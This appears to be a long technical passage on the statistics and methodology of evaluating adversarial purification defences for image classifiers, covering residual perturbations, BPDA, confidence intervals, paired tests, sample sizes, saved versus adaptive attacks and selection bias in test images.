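A denoiser that removes most of a perturbation may still fail because the rest is enough to fool the classifier. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested this without a denoiser. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs, deleted part of each known perturbation, and added the remainder to the clean image. This method doesn't otherwise alter the image, so any loss of accuracy comes from the remaining perturbation.

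Deleting a random 80% of an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 raised a ResNet-152 classifier's accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Deleting half made almost no difference. Gaussian noise in the same proportions hardly affected the classifier, so the damage depends more on the perturbation's pattern than on its size.

If the 80% deletion sets the perturbation to zero at four fifths of positions and leaves the rest at full strength, the ℓ2 length falls only to √0.2, or 45%, of the original. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 experiments, a compression rate near 0.45 gave less than 1% fixed-seed accuracy. The two experiments used different attacks and images, but both suggest that a perturbation has to shrink by much more than half for accuracy to recover.

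Niu and colleagues also split PGD perturbations into four wavelet bands, one with the coarse pattern and three with horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. At 8/255, removing the coarse band alone raised accuracy to 2%, and removing any single detail band left it at 0%. Removing the coarse band and two detail bands together raised it to 70%. This combined effect is far larger than the sum of the separate effects, so testing one band at a time would have suggested that none matters. The result also counts against defences that filter out only fine detail on the theory that perturbations lie there.

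Setting 75% of the difference between an autoencoder's clean and attacked codes to zero was more effective, but accuracy under PGD was still only about 48%.

These tests measure how much removal a classifier needs, not how much a real transformation achieves. The surviving perturbation equals the filtered perturbation only for a linear filter. For JPEG or a learned denoiser, the evaluator has to process the clean and attacked images separately and subtract the first result from the second. Adding that difference to the clean image and classifying the sum would extend Niu and colleagues' test to any stage. Classifying the processed clean image would show the harm done by the side effect. The perturbation should again come from an attack on the full variant, because an informed attacker will use whichever bands the defence preserves.

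### Maps of a purifier's response

An average can hide where in the image a purifier acts. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps this by adding five patterns of random noise to an image, each raising or lowering every pixel value by 16/255, and comparing the purified results with the purified original. For random purifiers, it averages the output over ten runs each time. A location counts as purified if its output never changes by more than 2/255, and as smooth if its output always changes in the same direction even though the added noise went both ways. All other locations count as sensitive.

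The researchers found far more smooth locations than purified ones, and conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and mostly push the output in a direction of their own. This agrees with Liu and Wei's finding that purified images cluster tightly around a point some distance from the original.

The maps may exaggerate the effect for random purifiers, though. Liu and Wei's radius of 3.282 corresponds to a typical variation of 15/255 per pixel value between runs on CIFAR-10. Averaging ten runs would reduce it to about 5/255, still more than twice the threshold. All five comparisons share one baseline, so an error in the baseline shifts all five results in the same direction and can make a location look smooth. The study used larger images and other purifiers, so these figures indicate only the scale of the problem. Fixing the random draws would remove the problem. The noise patterns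 were also random, so the maps do not show how a purifier responds to an attack.

The same study uses maps of clean images to explain why the identity is a better BPDA stand-in for blurring and JPEG, which return an image close to their input, than for diffusion purifiers. The study also computed perturbations on a fast DDIM purifier and tested them on other purifiers at 4/255. With the identity as the stand-in, the attack succeeded on 54–82% of images protected by two filters and JPEG, and on 16–64% of those protected by five diffusion purifiers. Using the DDIM purifier's real gradient instead raised the success rate by 14 to 28 percentage points against the filters and JPEG, and by 27 to 48 points against the diffusion purifiers.

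BPDA depends on how a purifier's output responds to a change in its input, though the output's closeness to the input is a useful warning sign. A purifier that brightened every image by the same amount would be far from the identity but have exactly the same gradient, as long as no values were clipped. Shrinking all changes equally would not matter to PGD either, since each step uses only the signs of the gradient. Diffusion purifiers more likely cause difficulty because they shrink changes in some directions much more than in others, and because the classifier's gradient at the purified image differs from its gradient at the input.

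Rounding shows why both the side effect and the response need checking. Suppose a transformation rounds pixel values to 16 levels spaced 17 apart, and the attacker raises every value by 1. If the original values are evenly spread, about one in 17 crosses a rounding boundary and its output rises by 17, while the other outputs do not change. The average change is still 1, so the identity is a good stand-in for the rounding. But the ℓ2 length of the perturbation grows by a factor of √17, or about 4.1, even though rounding removes it from 94% of the values. For stages that round, an evaluator should report the share of values that still differ alongside the compression rate.

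## How precise a comparison on a few hundred images is

Robust accuracies, compression rates and feature errors are all averages over a sample of test images, and the sample is often small because attacks on purifiers are so slow. One ImageNet evaluation by Liu and colleagues took about seven days on eight graphics cards to cover 1,024 images, or about 79 minutes per image on one card. At that rate, a single card would need seven and a half years for the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. An ablation multiplies the computing time, because every variant needs its own attack.

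Much of the computing time goes to the defence itself. Nie and colleagues found that classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, and an attack runs the pipeline hundreds or thousands of times per image. Räber and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images by default for their codecs but only 64 in one test of a diffusion purifier. Face recognition research faces the same limit. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested defences on 372 pairs of photographs because running all their attacks on one model took about a day on one graphics card.

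### The error in a single accuracy

Suppose that an evaluator picks n test images at random and that a share p of them survive the attack. The standard error of p, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. The table gives its width for a robust accuracy of 45%.

| Images | Value of one image, in points | 95% interval, in points |
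|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | ±9.8 |
| 512 | 0.20 | ±4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | ±1.0 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many images. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000, so a claim about such images in general can be precise only to about ±1.0.

The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled. It doesn't account for bias in how the evaluator chose them, or for overestimates of robustness caused by a weak attack. DiffPure's original estimate of 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 images has an interval of about 66.7 to 74.6%, but Lee and Kim's stronger attack lowered the estimate to 46.84%.

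The simple formula also fails for very small samples and for accuracies near 0 or 100%. If no image survives, it gives 0 ± 0, as if the evaluator were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true accuracy that would make the observed result unsurprising. With z = 1.96,

centre = ( p + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

half-width = z / ( 1 + z²/n ) · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

In the small diffusion test by Räber and colleagues, 9 of the 64 images (14.1%) stayed correctly classified at every step of the attack. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 7.6% to 24.6%, so the true rate could easily be around half or one and a half times the measured one. Even if none of the 64 images had stayed correctly classified, the interval would have extended up to 5.7%.

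### Comparing two variants on the same images

Evaluators usually test both variants on the same clean images, although the perturbations differ. The common method of checking whether the variants' intervals overlap wastes information because it ignores this pairing. Only the discordant pairs, meaning the images that one variant classifies correctly under attack and the other does not, give information about which variant is better.

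Here is an invented result for 512 images.

| | Variant B correct | Variant B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A correct | 200 | 40 |
| Variant A wrong | 20 | 252 |

Variant A has an accuracy of 46.9% and variant B 43.0%, a difference of 3.9 points. McNemar's test uses only the 60 discordant pairs. If the variants were equally accurate, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. With b pairs favouring A and c favouring B, the test statistic is

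(b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 60 = 6.67

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. The standard error of the difference is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = 1.5 points

so the 95% interval is about 1.0 to 6.9 points. If the evaluator had treated the two results as coming from separate samples, the standard error would have been 3.1 points, the interval −2.2 to 10.0, and the p-value about 0.2. The data are the same, but the second analysis would have missed the difference.

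Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better when there are few discordant pairs. Five pairs that all favour the same variant give p = 0.06, and six give p = 0.03. A difference of fewer than six images therefore cannot reach the usual 5% level, even if the variants agree on every other image. Six images are 1.2 percentage points on a sample of 512 and 3 on a sample of 200.

Pairing, or testing both variants on the same images, helps more when the variants disagree on fewer images. Two versions of one deterministic pipeline may disagree on 5% of images, in which case pairing greatly narrows the interval. A purifier and an adversarially trained network may disagree on 40%, in which case pairing has little advantage over using separate samples.

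### Checking a published difference

Papers rarely report the discordant pairs, but a reader can learn something from the totals. If two variants differ by D images, McNemar's test reaches the 5% level only when the number of discordant pairs is below

(D / 1.96)²

The fine-tuned DDPM purifier of Liu and colleagues classified 527 of 1,024 attacked images correctly, compared with 484 before fine-tuning. With this difference (D = 43), the gain is significant at the 5% level if the two versions disagree, with one right and the other wrong, on at most 481 images (47%). Two unrelated classifiers with these accuracies would disagree on about 513, and two versions of the same purifier probably disagree on fewer. The gain is therefore very probably more than luck in the choice of images, even though a test that treats the two results as independent samples gives p = 0.06.

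A smaller result from the same study is less certain. Telling the attacker the forward noise lowered DDPM's accuracy by 1.86 points, or 19 images. This drop would be significant only if fewer than 94 images (9%) changed outcome. A random purifier's outcomes may well differ on that many images from one run to the next, so the effect may be small or absent.

The totals also limit the number of discordant pairs, which can't exceed the two variants' combined correct answers or their combined wrong answers, whichever is smaller. Shapira and colleagues trained face-recognition networks to withstand attacks that use an image generator to change features such as a person's apparent age or pose. Under one such attack, the trained network still matched 182 of 216 pairs of photographs correctly, and the original network matched 153. The wrong answers add up to 97, and even with 97 discordant pairs the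 test would give p = 0.003, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, however the two networks' answers pair up.

At the other extreme, the paper mentions a few settings in which an older defence did better by 0.4 to 0.7 points, a difference that amounts to a single pair of photographs in each case.

The same experiments include DiffPure, tested with attacks that did not take it into account. It raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points under one attack and lowered it by up to 6.0 under another. On the larger test set, a 6.0-point drop is a net loss of 13 pairs out of 216, which would be significant only if DiffPure changed the result for fewer than 44 pairs. The drop appeared at every attack strength, but these tests reuse the same faces, so they are not independent confirmations. The agreement between the two test sets is better evidence of a drop.

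### The error of an interaction

An interaction between a transformation and a denoiser is calculated from four accuracies. If each variant had its own random sample of images, the four variances would add, and the interaction would have about twice the standard error of one accuracy. With 512 images per variant and accuracies near 50%, the interval would be ±8.7 points. Accuracies near zero have smaller variances, so in the earlier invented example, with accuracies of 2, 12, 25 and 47%, the interaction of 12 points would have an interval of about ±6.5 points.

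If all four variants classify the same images, the evaluator can do better by calculating an interaction for each image. Let c be 1 if a variant classifies image i correctly under attack, and 0 otherwise:

dᵢ = cᵢ(both) − cᵢ(T only) − cᵢ(D only) + cᵢ(neither)

The mean of dᵢ is the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √n. The table shows this calculation for the same example, assuming that each better variant correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do.

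| Variants that classify the image correctly | Images | dᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 10 | 0 |
| All except the bare classifier | 51 | −1 |
| Denoiser only, and both stages | 67 | 0 |
| Both stages together, but no other | 113 | +1 |
| None | 271 | 0 |

The interaction is (113 − 51)/512, or 12.1 points, and the interval is now ±4.8 points. The table also separates the 113 images that need both stages from the 51 that either stage could have handled alone. Pairing helps less when the two stages succeed on different images, and sometimes it does not narrow the interval at all.

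The bootstrap gives the same kind of interval without a formula. The evaluator draws 512 images at random from the 512 tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interaction. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. The four results for an image have to stay together in every draw, because drawing separately for each variant would lose the pairing.

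The bootstrap also works for Shapley shares and for robust accuracy as a fraction of clean accuracy, which have no simple interval formula. Like the simple interval, it fails when every image was misclassified, because every redrawn sample then has an accuracy of zero.

Some published interactions are large enough to distinguish from zero despite this uncertainty. For the DDPM purifier of Liu and colleagues, the interaction between keeping the forward and reverse draws secret was −16.6 points on 1,024 images. Even if the four results came from separate samples, the interval would be only ±5.7 points. The gains from the two kinds of secrecy therefore clearly overlap, although one of the gains used to calculate the interaction, the 1.86 points for the forward draws, could be zero.

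### How many images a comparison needs

Before running an attack, an evaluator can work out how many images would reveal a difference of a given size. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the difference is real. For a true difference δ and a share d of discordant pairs, the number of images is about

n = 7.85 · (d − δ²) / δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For separate samples, the sum of the two variances p(1 − p) replaces d − δ². The last column of the table assumes accuracies near 50%.

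| True difference | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant | Separate samples, per variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,900 | 5,900 | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 | 1,570 |

With 512 images, an ablation can reliably detect differences of about 5 points, provided that the variants agree on most images. A true difference of 2 points would be significant only about 30% of the time, even if the variants disagreed on only 10% of images. Those significant results would overestimate the difference, because an observed difference must be at least about 2.7 points to reach significance in a sample of that size. Small gains that are significant in small samples therefore tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

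A pilot run on 50 or 100 images gives a rough estimate of the share of discordant pairs. At 79 minutes per image, one card would take about 107 days per variant to process the 1,950 images needed to detect a difference of 2 points.

Weakening the attack in order to test more images is usually a mistake. More images are worth testing only after the attack has stopped improving. When Liu and colleagues made their ImageNet attack twenty times longer, DiffPure's accuracy fell by more than 11 points. With the same computation, they could have run the shorter attack on twenty times as many images and narrowed the interval to ±0.7 points, but the measured accuracy would have been at least 11 points too high.

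### Draws, restarts and training runs

Random defences add a second kind of variation, because the same image may survive on one draw and fail on the next. Let qᵢ be the probability that image i survives on a random draw. If the evaluator averages m draws per image, the variance of the measured accuracy is

variance = [ variance of qᵢ across images + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / m ] / n

More draws per image shrink only the second term. With one draw per image, the two terms add up to the ordinary binomial variance, so the simple interval already includes the randomness of the defence.

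Many papers repeat an evaluation on the same images and report the spread between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of images. Suppose a defence always classifies half of all images correctly under attack and always misclassifies the rest. Every run on the same 512 images would give the same accuracy, so the spread would be zero, but a new set of 512 could easily give a result 4 points away. Nie and colleagues report 70.64 ± 0.39% for DiffPure on a fixed set of 512 images. The uncertainty from the choice of images is ±3.9 points, ten times as large.

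It is also hard to estimate the spread between runs from only a few runs. With three runs, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured value. With seven, it could still be about twice the measured value.

The randomness of a defence creates discordant pairs unrelated to the difference between variants. If every image had a 90% chance of surviving, two runs of the same pipeline would disagree on 18% of images. Averaging several draws per image for each variant and comparing the averages image by image removes much of this noise. The standard error is again the standard deviation of the per-image differences divided by √n.

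In one DiffPure ablation, Nie and colleagues also randomised the amount of forward noise by drawing the diffusion time from a range. Robust accuracy was 70.64% with a fixed time, 72.14% with a narrow range and 69.21% with a wider one. They suggest that a little of this randomness may help on average. The gain of 1.5 points is about eight images. It would be significant only if no more than 15 of the 512 images changed outcome between the two settings, which is very unlikely for a purifier this random. The runs with the narrow range also varied by ±1.45 points.

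Restarts are part of an attack's strength, not repeated measurements, because the attacker keeps only the most damaging result for each image. To measure how much the attack's randomness affects the result, the evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure, including the restarts.

Training is the source of variation that more test images cannot reduce. An interval calculated from images applies to the particular denoiser or classifier tested, but authors usually want to make a claim about a design. If the evaluator trains each variant k times, the variance of the difference is roughly

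variance = σ²(images) / n + 2 · σ²(training) / k

where σ²(images) is the variance of the per-image differences and σ²(training) is the variance between training runs. Suppose, for example, that accuracy varies by 1 point (one standard deviation) between runs and that the evaluator trains each variant three times. The 95% interval for the difference is then about ±2.3 points, even with an unlimited number of images. The multiplier is larger than 1.96 here because six training runs give only a rough idea of the variation.

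An evaluator who uses the same published weights in every variant avoids this cost, but the conclusion then holds only for those weights.

### Testing several differences at once

If none of 20 independent comparisons reflects a real difference, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Ablations can quickly reach this many comparisons. A four-way table involves five tests, because each of the two stages has two gains and there is one interaction between them. Mustafa and colleagues could have filled 27 such tables.

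The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, k. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With five tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01, so the invented 40-to-20 split would be borderline. Keeping 80% power at that level takes about 50% more images.

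Choosing one main comparison before running the attacks sacrifices less statistical power than correcting for multiple comparisons. The other results can still appear, labelled as exploratory. Running many attacks on one variant and keeping the worst result for each image needs no such correction, because the attacks together produce a single accuracy.

### Three gains of a few points

Nie and colleagues checked their 512 images against full test sets, which few others have done. They attacked adversarially trained networks on the subset and compared the results with the networks' RobustBench scores. One ImageNet network scored 31.06% on the subset and 29.22% on the full set. They conclude that most networks' scores differ by less than 1.5 percentage points between the two sets and that the ranking of the methods stays the same.

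Their figures are a little less reassuring, since 9 of the 25 comparisons differ by more than 1.5 points and the largest gap is 3.01. Three pairs of networks with the same architecture swap ranks, although the networks in each pair were within a point of each other on the full set. A random sample of 512 images would be off by more than 1.5 points about half the time, so these differences don't mean that anything was wrong with the subset.

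The gaps between subset and full-set scores are not independent, because a sample of images can be slightly too easy or too hard for most networks at once. Under the ℓ∞ attacks, 14 of 15 networks scored higher on the subset, and the average rise across all the networks was 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet. Under the ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 7 of 10 networks scored lower, each by less than a point. This is the strongest practical argument for testing every network on the same images. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure scored 40.93% and the best earlier network 37.89% on the same subset, a gain of 3.0 points. Comparing DiffPure's subset score with the earlier network's full-set score of 34.96% would have made the gain appear to be 6.0 points.

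Even the gain of 3.0 points is uncertain. It amounts to about 16 images and would be significant only if the two defences disagreed on fewer than 63 images. An adversarially trained network and an ordinary classifier with a purifier in front of it probably disagree on many more.

The second case involves certified accuracy, where the cost comes from classifying many noisy copies of each image instead of from an attack. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, split the noise of ordinary randomised smoothing between two steps. A learned network looks at a first noisy copy of the image and produces a mask that picks out the relevant parts. The system then adds noise to the masked image, and the classifier uses both copies. The total noise budget σ is the same as in the ordinary method, because the two noise levels satisfy

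1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

This keeps the noise strength equal, so the comparison isolates the two-step design fairly well. Lyu and colleagues report gains of 1 to 15 points in standard accuracy on two benchmarks of smaller images, and up to 1.6 points in certified accuracy on ImageNet.

A subset of 200 images would be enough to detect the largest of these gains but not the ImageNet one. A gain of 15 points is 30 images, which is significant however the two methods' errors overlap. The ImageNet gain of 1.6 points is about three images, and a paired test needs a difference of at least six to reach significance. If one method were right and the other wrong on 10% of images, detecting this gain reliably would take about 3,100 images.

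The number of noisy copies also introduces bias as well as scatter. The certified radius depends on a lower confidence bound for the share of copies that receive the winning label. If all 1,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 99.3%, which limits the radius to 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 3.81σ. Two variants certified with different numbers of copies are therefore not comparable at large radii, even on the same images.

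*NADD* is the third case. It reports 44.23 ± 0.67% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, compared with 42.15 ± 0.64% for the purifier of Lee and Kim, and presents the gain of about 2.07 points as a new record. The ± figures describe variation across repeated runs, seven for each configuration of *NADD*, on a fixed random subset of 512 images, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images.

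On 512 images, a gain of 2.07 points is between 10 and 11 images. If the earlier result came from a separate sample of 512 images, the 95% interval for the difference is about −4 to 8 points and the p-value is 0.5. If both results used the same images, the gain would be significant only if the two purifiers disagreed on fewer than 30 of them. Readers can't check this from the published figures, because *NADD* copies other purifiers' results from their own papers. *NADD*'s lead over Lee and Kim under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with the smaller of two classifiers, is 0.62 points, or about three images.

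*NADD* defends its use of a subset by citing earlier authors, including Nie and colleagues, who found no significant difference between results on a subset and on the whole test set. But the gaps in that check reached 2.93 points on ImageNet, more than the gain that *NADD* claims. These gaps would have mattered less if *NADD* had rerun the older purifiers on its own 512 images, because the choice of images would then have affected both sides of the comparison.

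*NADD* may still be an improvement. The evidence that it is faster is much stronger, since it takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 46.98 for the earlier system, and no choice of images could explain that difference. Its 2-point gain in robust accuracy is unproven, and so is any division of that gain between the extra noise and the ring correction.

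## What a limited adversarial test set leaves out

Testing more images would show whether *NADD*'s 2-point gain is real for the attacks, classifier and kind of image already tested. No number of extra images would show how the purifier does against other attacks or reduce the error from a biased choice of images.

### Saved images and new attacks

Attacks on purifiers are slow, so evaluators often compute the perturbations once, on the undefended classifier, and then test every variant of the defence on the saved images. This measures how often each variant restores the right label on those images, but an attacker who knew about the defence would compute different perturbations.

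In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) test their purifier, EditorClean, which adds light Gaussian noise and rebuilds the picture with an image-editing network. They ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on a ResNet-50 with no purifier, using 1,024 random ImageNet images, and then passed the attacked images through each purifier. They acknowledge this limit, calling the setting "non-adaptive" and stating that they did not compute gradients through the purifiers.

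| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on saved attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| DiffPure | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| EditorClean | 69.0 | 65.6 |

The attack lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points with DiffPure and 3.4 with EditorClean, so EditorClean's higher accuracy on attacked images probably comes from damaging images less in general. On the same saved images, EditorClean's accuracy of 65.6% is 2.4 points higher than DiffPure's. The improvement would look like 25 points if EditorClean's result were compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues measured when they attacked DiffPure itself, with the same budget, noise level and type of classifier.

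These results support the claim that EditorClean restores the correct label on most of the saved images. The paper's remark that both purifiers "substantially restore robustness" is a slightly stronger claim.

Saved images are a better test for the paper's main subject, which is removing a perturbation that the owner of a photograph added before publishing it so that editing programs would fail on it. The owner can't revise the perturbation after seeing the purifier, while someone attacking a classifier usually can.

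Testing on saved perturbations can also hide what one part of a defence contributes. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) placed purifiers in front of a vision-language model as it chose one of five products on a shop page. The attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible amount. One purifier, DC-4, adds noise and removes it in four steps, with more noise in the regions the model attends to. Another version, DC-4+, uses stronger noise in the other regions.

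| Defence | Saved perturbations | New perturbations added | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 87.5 | 57.5 | 30.0 |
| DC-4+ | 89.2 | 80.8 | 8.4 |
| Purifier with the same noise everywhere | 85.0 | 50.8 | 34.2 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 | 31.7 |
| Gaussian noise alone | 39.6 | 12.1 | 27.5 |

The saved perturbations came from attacks on the undefended model, and the new ones from attacks through each defence. The extra noise in DC-4+ seems to add 1.7 points, or one page in 60, on the saved perturbations, but 23.3 points on the new ones. Part of that larger gain may come from stopping the attack too early. When Lin and colleagues ran a longer attack on 20 pages, accuracy for the purifier with uniform noise fell by another 15 points, but they did not repeat the check on DC-4+.

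Perturbations saved from an attack on the complete pipeline would have the opposite bias. They work best against that pipeline, so removing a stage might seem to improve robustness.

Running a longer attack on the undefended classifier does not necessarily make the saved images a stricter test. In *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) ran PGD on an undefended ResNet-152 for up to 100 steps and then smoothed the attacked images. Accuracy fell at first but rose again as the attack got longer, perhaps because the perturbations became too closely fitted to the undefended classifier.

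The file format matters too. Tang and colleagues stored their PGD images as JPEG files, so JPEG compression, itself a common input transformation, had already altered the images before they reached any filter. Even a lossless 8-bit format rounds each pixel value, so an evaluator should reload the saved files and check that they still fool the undefended classifier.

Saved images are still useful for ruling out defences. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, cleans each saved fake with the same generative model that produced it, which favours the defence. A purifier that fails even with this advantage is unlikely to withstand an informed attacker.

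A defence's success on a saved test set is weaker evidence than its failure. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the purifiers tested only 25.7% of the time on average, but perturbations computed through one purifier often worked on the others. Adding perturbations computed through another purifier is therefore an easy way to make a saved set harder.

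### Images that are easy to defend

Tang and colleagues also showed that the choice of images can easily make one defence look best. They started with the 39,156 ImageNet validation images that ResNet-152 labelled correctly, attacked them with PGD, and applied several smoothing filters. With anisotropic diffusion, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, 72.2% of the attacked images (about 28,000) were classified correctly.

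From these, the researchers kept more than 20,000 that the classifier labelled with high confidence. On this subset, anisotropic diffusion scored 100%, a mean filter 93.79% and a bilateral filter 88.51%. When they instead chose the subset for one of the other two filters, that filter scored 100% and the remaining two scored 89 to 94%.

Tang and colleagues built these subsets as a warning. The usual confidence interval assumes a random sample, like the 512 images that Nie and colleagues drew. For 20,000 images it would be very narrow, but it is not valid once the results have influenced which images stay in the test.

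An unrepresentative set can also reverse a comparison between a transformation and a denoiser. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) collected 434,337 photographs that three ImageNet classifiers all labelled correctly. Only 15,554 of them (3.6%) kept the right label on all three classifiers under PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), and the researchers call these images robust.

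The next table compares robust images with others from the collection, in sets of 5,000, using a ResNet-50 classifier under the same attack. BaRT applies random transformations, while ResUpNet is a denoising defence designed to restore the image's brightness channel.

| Image set | No defence | BaRT | ResUpNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust 1 | 4 | 11 | 35 |
| Non-robust 2 | 3 | 12 | 33 |
| Non-robust 3 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
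| Robust 1 | 100 | 98 | 85 |
| Robust 2 | 100 | 98 | 85 |
| Robust 3 | 100 | 97 | 87 |

ResUpNet gives two to three times as many correct labels as BaRT on the non-robust images, but BaRT gives more on the robust images. The attack fails on almost all of the robust images even without a defence, so the comparison on them shows only which defence introduces fewer errors.

The robust images tend to have more uniform textures, and none came from 396 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A test set built from a few visually simple classes could therefore favour the gentler defence by accident.

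### Which images count in the denominator

Many authors test only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. The usual reason, which Pestana and colleagues cite, is that an attack on an already misclassified image succeeds by default. But this filter changes the denominator of robust accuracy and can therefore change which variant looks better. Here is an invented result for 1,000 images.

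| Images counted | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 540 of 1,000 (54.0%) | 490 of 1,000 (49.0%) |
| Images the variant labels correctly before the attack | 540 of 900 (60.0%) | 490 of 700 (70.0%) |
| Images both label correctly before the attack | 460 of 680 (67.6%) | 480 of 680 (70.6%) |

Variant A is better over all images because B mislabels 300 of them before any attack, although B is better at keeping the labels it gets right. The second row exaggerates B's advantage because it leaves out the difficult images that B mislabels, as in Gao and colleagues' Gaussian example. The first row should be the main result because it counts every failure. The third can supplement it if the author states how many images remain.

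Testing only on images that the bare classifier gets right gives all variants the same denominator, but it usually makes robust accuracy look higher. The 72.2% for anisotropic diffusion would be 56.5% of the full validation set if the excluded images counted as failures. In a later test by Lin and colleagues, DC-4 was 83.2% accurate on the 273 of 300 pages that the undefended model answered correctly. Under the same assumption, its accuracy over all 300 pages would be 75.7%. The filter also excludes any image that the bare classifier gets wrong but the defended pipeline gets right.

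### Attacks, budgets and classifiers that nobody tried

A confidence interval accounts for the choice of images but not for attacks that nobody ran. Lin and colleagues tested a differentiable version of JPEG at quality 20 on 126 photographs containing text. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 70.6%, with a 95% interval of 62.7 to 78.3%. Some of the perturbations were optimised to survive JPEG, but only at qualities from 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation optimised for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 58.5%, which is below the interval. Using 100 times as many images with the original attacks would have narrowed the interval to about ±0.8 points, leaving 58.5% even further outside it.

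The missing attack can also affect one variant much more than another. On the shop pages, adding APGD to the saved perturbations left the purifier DC-4 almost unchanged at 86.7%, while the best simple transformation with a similar effect on clean accuracy fell from 40.0% to 16.7%. DC-4's lead therefore grew from 47.5 to 70.0 percentage points.

Carlini and colleagues explain why random sampling cannot measure worst-case robustness. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. Testing more images gives a more precise estimate of average performance but does not improve the search for worst-case failures.

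Changing the budget or classifier can reverse the ranking of two defences even on the same images. On Pestana and colleagues' first robust set, BaRT led ResUpNet by 98% to 85% at a budget of 0.01, but ResUpNet led by 82% to 62% at 0.02. With VGG-16 as the classifier, ResUpNet also led at 0.01, by 66% to 56%.

The dataset also matters. Lin and colleagues found that shrinking the input to 256 by 256 pixels before purification lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points on questions about text in photographs, but by 16.5 points on the shop pages. Shrinking degrades small letters more than product photographs, so a test on photographs of objects might miss much of the damage.

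Adding attacks to a test set helps only if they differ from those already in it. Carlini and colleagues note that the basic iterative method is almost the same as PGD apart from its starting point, so running both adds little. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, because the defence may have overfitted to it. Räber and colleagues similarly criticise the designers of an improved defence for testing it only against the attack that had broken its predecessor.

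No experiment can cover every attack, so authors have to state the limits of their claims. If they claim robustness only to perturbations of up to 4/255, a successful attack at 16/255 does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical value.

### Tuning on the images later reported

The noise level and the strength of the denoiser are settings. If an evaluator tries several and reports the best result on the same images, the accuracy will tend to be too high, because the winning setting may suit those images by chance. For k equally good settings, when any two disagree on a share d of n images, the expected excess is roughly

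excess = √( d / 2n ) · (expected maximum of k standard normal values)

With ten settings, 200 images and 10% disagreement, the excess is about 2.4 points. A pipeline with two stages and ten settings for each has 100 combinations, which raises the excess to about 4.0 points. The larger search would make the second stage appear to add 1.5 points even if it did nothing.

Tang and colleagues tuned their filters on the same attacked images on which they reported results, but with 39,156 images, picking the best of ten settings would inflate accuracy by only 0.2 points. They also calculated accuracy with the best number of smoothing steps chosen separately for each image. It rose from 72.2% to 83.6% at a budget of 0.01 and from 55.5% to 70.1% at 0.05. This choice requires the true labels, so they present these figures as upper bounds.

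To avoid this bias, an evaluator can divide the images into three groups before starting:

1. The training group is for training the denoiser, and the classifier if the experiment retrains it.
2. The tuning group is for choosing the noise level, denoiser strength, number of votes and attack settings, separately for each variant.
3. The test group is for the final comparison, after every setting is fixed.

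Near-duplicates, such as frames of the same video, belong in the same group. If the final results prompt a change to the defence, the test group has become a tuning group and the evaluator needs new test images.

Lin and colleagues held out a separate set of 1,000 text questions and 300 shop pages, with products from classes that did not appear in the development set. They chose the competing transformations by clean accuracy, without using attacked images. DC-4's lead over the best of them was still large on the held-out pages, at 39.2 points, compared with 47.5 on the development pages.

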